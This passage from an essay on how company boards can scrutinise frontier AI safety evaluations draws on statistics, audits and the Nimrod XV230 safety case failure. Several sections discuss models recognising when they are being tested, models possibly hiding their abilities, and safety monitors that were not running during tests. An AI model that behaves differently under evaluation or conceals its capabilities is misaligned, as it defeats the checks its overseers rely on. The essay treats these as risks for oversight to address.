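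Some evidence supports this concern. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of each of six models. Given one test prompt and one prompt typical of real use, each classifier would have picked out the test more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The paper also reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being under test so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

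A model that can recognise a test doesn't necessarily behave worse outside it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, treats recognising a test and changing safety-related behaviour as separate questions. It warns that safety claims can mislead if they don't specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured. A director who hears that "the model showed no evaluation awareness" can therefore ask which kind the staff tested for.

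### How much a clean result should reassure

A clean result can still be good evidence, depending on how rare the failure is. Kaur's calculations use a test with 520 prompts. Suppose a director thinks a model's failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. A clean result lowers the chance of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it lowers that chance only to 44%. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

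Better testers can compensate for a small sample. Suppose a team would break an unsafe model on 90% of its attempts and a safe one on 10%. By Kaur's arithmetic, a single failed attempt by this team is as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts would be for a failure rate of 0.1%. The figures are illustrative, but they suggest one of the best questions a lay director could ask, which is whether the testers would have broken the model if it were unsafe. Staff could answer by giving the same testers an older model with known weaknesses.

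The tests may also have missed whole types of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a way to set an upper limit on the chance that the next use will bring a type of failure nobody has yet seen. It compares this limit with the true chance in 1,000 simulated rounds of testing, each with 3,000 sessions drawn from a collection of 4,961. The true chance could be calculated because the whole collection was known. A company launching a model can't make this comparison in advance because it doesn't know what its future users will do.

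### The Nimrod safety case

People can also fail to ask questions that require no statistics. On 2 September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during mid-air refuelling and ignited on a hot pipe. The Ministry of Defence had a safety case for the aircraft, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that it was safe for its intended use. A Model Report's justification for accepting systemic risk has a similar purpose.

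*The Nimrod Review* (2009), led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, examined how the safety case had missed the danger. Its executive summary appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the work on the safety case but left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", with the hot pipe in both groups. At meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The ministry's project team did not read BAE's reports carefully, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of them. The project team later classed the fire hazard as "tolerable".

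Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so preparing its safety case became a paperwork exercise. An AI company could make the same mistake if its previous models had caused no known disaster.

The Nimrod safety case shows what a lay director could contribute, although no company board approved it. Someone with no knowledge of aircraft could have asked how many hazards were still open and who had read the reports. BAE might have given a misleading answer to the first question, so that person should also have asked to see the list of hazards.

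In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. He said that military safety cases in general were too long and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. He also said that they set out to argue that equipment was safe instead of looking for reasons it might not be. He recommended calling them "risk cases" and having the people who fly and maintain the aircraft help write them. He still considered safety cases invaluable when organisations use them properly.

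The Nimrod accident alone can't show how often safety cases fail. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* criticises a safety specialist for giving Nimrod too much weight compared with more favourable accounts. Evidence that safety cases work is also hard to find, and *Safety Cases* (2020) asks which research methods could provide it. But according to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, safety cases after Nimrod were still too often a collection of evidence with no coherent argument connecting it to the claim of safety.

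### Reasons for doubt

Lay directors can test part of a technical safety conclusion. Many of the failures in the Nimrod case had nothing to do with science, and most of the questions about the 1,000 runs require only arithmetic. But lay directors can't judge the science, and a well-prepared executive can answer almost any lay question with something that sounds right. This is a serious problem for directors who work alone, especially when they have to decide what test results show about real use. For that, they have to rely on someone else's judgement and should choose that person carefully.

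Expert directors may not solve this, because they often share the staff's assumptions. If they all believe that models don't hide their abilities, nobody will ask for evidence. QinetiQ had the expertise to question the Nimrod safety case but did not use it. Haddon-Cave cites the safety researcher Tim Kelly, who argues that writing a safety case and challenging one take different skills, and that organisations too often lack people who can challenge one. A board could therefore look for a director with a record of finding flaws in other people's tests. It could also add someone from another field, such as drug trials, who would not share those assumptions.

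Management also controls most of what directors see, and Schuett points out that executives may tell directors what they want to hear. Asking good questions doesn't fix this, as BAE's conduct shows. Directors need a source of information that management can't edit, and they need to know it exists.

The objection I find hardest to dismiss would be that approval spreads blame without adding scrutiny.

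Three organisations were responsible for the Nimrod safety case, and each seems to have relied on another to check it. A board could likewise sign a risk report without checking it, as some insurers' boards have done with the ORSA. Board approval adds scrutiny only if directors have the power and time to refuse it and must record their reasons.

At most AI companies, the board's limited involvement is a bigger problem than directors' difficulty in testing technical safety conclusions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found board-level risk oversight at only three of 12 developers. In most cases, chief executives kept substantial discretion over whether to go ahead, and boards did not challenge them enough.

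### What would help directors

Schuett's main proposal is an internal audit team that reports directly to the board. The chief risk officer tells directors how high the risk is, and the head of internal audit advises them on how far to trust that report. Auditors could examine how the company chose its tests and whether it left any dangerous capabilities untested. They could also sit in on discussions of the results, because the people who evaluate a model often helped build it and may play down bad news.

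Schuett acknowledges that management can gain informal influence over auditors and that few people know both auditing and AI. Gomez and colleagues address the shortage of skills by combining an internal head of audit with outside specialists. They distinguish three kinds of audit:

- Audits of the model provide the most direct evidence of dangerous capabilities, but they are expensive and go out of date quickly.
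- Audits of the surrounding systems check controls such as monitoring and access. An audit of this kind might have found that OpenAI's monitors were not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.
- Audits of governance check who decides and how staff raise concerns. These are cheaper and stay valid for longer.

An AI company might prefer the cheapest kind of audit, but Haddon-Cave complained that auditors of safety cases checked the process and ignored the substance. A governance audit could confirm that the safety committee had met and read a report, even if the report was wrong. Gomez and colleagues favour combining all three kinds of audit, with some done more often than others.

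A board could also hire its own technical adviser. The Nimrod case shows that independence is not enough, so the contract should require the adviser to read the full test results and give the board a written opinion, much like the one an Irish insurer's actuary gives on the ORSA. Anthropic's criteria for outside reviewers would be a good model. Under them, reviewers should know how tests can mislead and should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income and reputation. METR's criticism of Anthropic's August report shows that an outsider can dispute a developer's conclusion, and an adviser to the board could do so before the company acts on it.

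Written dissents cost much less. If two engineers disagree about a test, a lay director may not know who is right but can see where the conclusion is weakest. The board could ask each dissenter which result would change their mind, then have the staff run that test. Dissents should reach the directors unedited and before the decision. A lack of dissent is weak evidence that the conclusion is sound, since staff may share a blind spot or fear for their jobs. Schuett suggests that internal auditors could protect staff who fear speaking up by giving them a contact outside management.

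Thresholds that the board sets in advance make it harder for a company to lower its standards when a launch is close, but they can discourage honesty. According to GovAI, Anthropic argued that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered costly safeguards or even a pause. Tests also change too quickly for a board to set them long in advance.

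The board could instead set the standard of evidence and let staff choose the test. For example, it might require evidence that no more than ten in a million attempts succeed, using a grader that catches at least 90% of known failures. That would take about 333,000 runs if the grader found no successes. Staff would know before they started whether this was feasible. If it wasn't, they would have to tell the board and rely on other evidence or safeguards, such as restricting who can use the model. Someone who isn't responsible for the launch date should judge whether the model meets the standard, to reduce the incentive Anthropic described.

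Directors could also choose some of the scenarios, as insurers' boards should do for the ORSA. They might ask staff to assume that the model can always tell when it is being tested, and to explain which safeguards would still work. Or they could ask for a reverse stress test, which starts from a disaster, such as a nationwide power cut, and works back to its possible causes. Lay directors can do this well because it depends more on imagination and knowledge of the company than on technical skill. But they may pick dramatic scenarios over likely ones, so they should not choose all the scenarios.

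GovAI suggests Anthropic could require board approval before it releases any model above a certain capability level, and thinks this would be a relatively small burden. The other remedies would take more time. Schuett thinks internal auditors would probably have found flaws in some of OpenAI's risk assessment methods for GPT-4. This might have delayed the release by weeks or months beyond the six months the company spent on safety work. He argues such a delay could also benefit the developer, because a rushed release can damage its finances and reputation.
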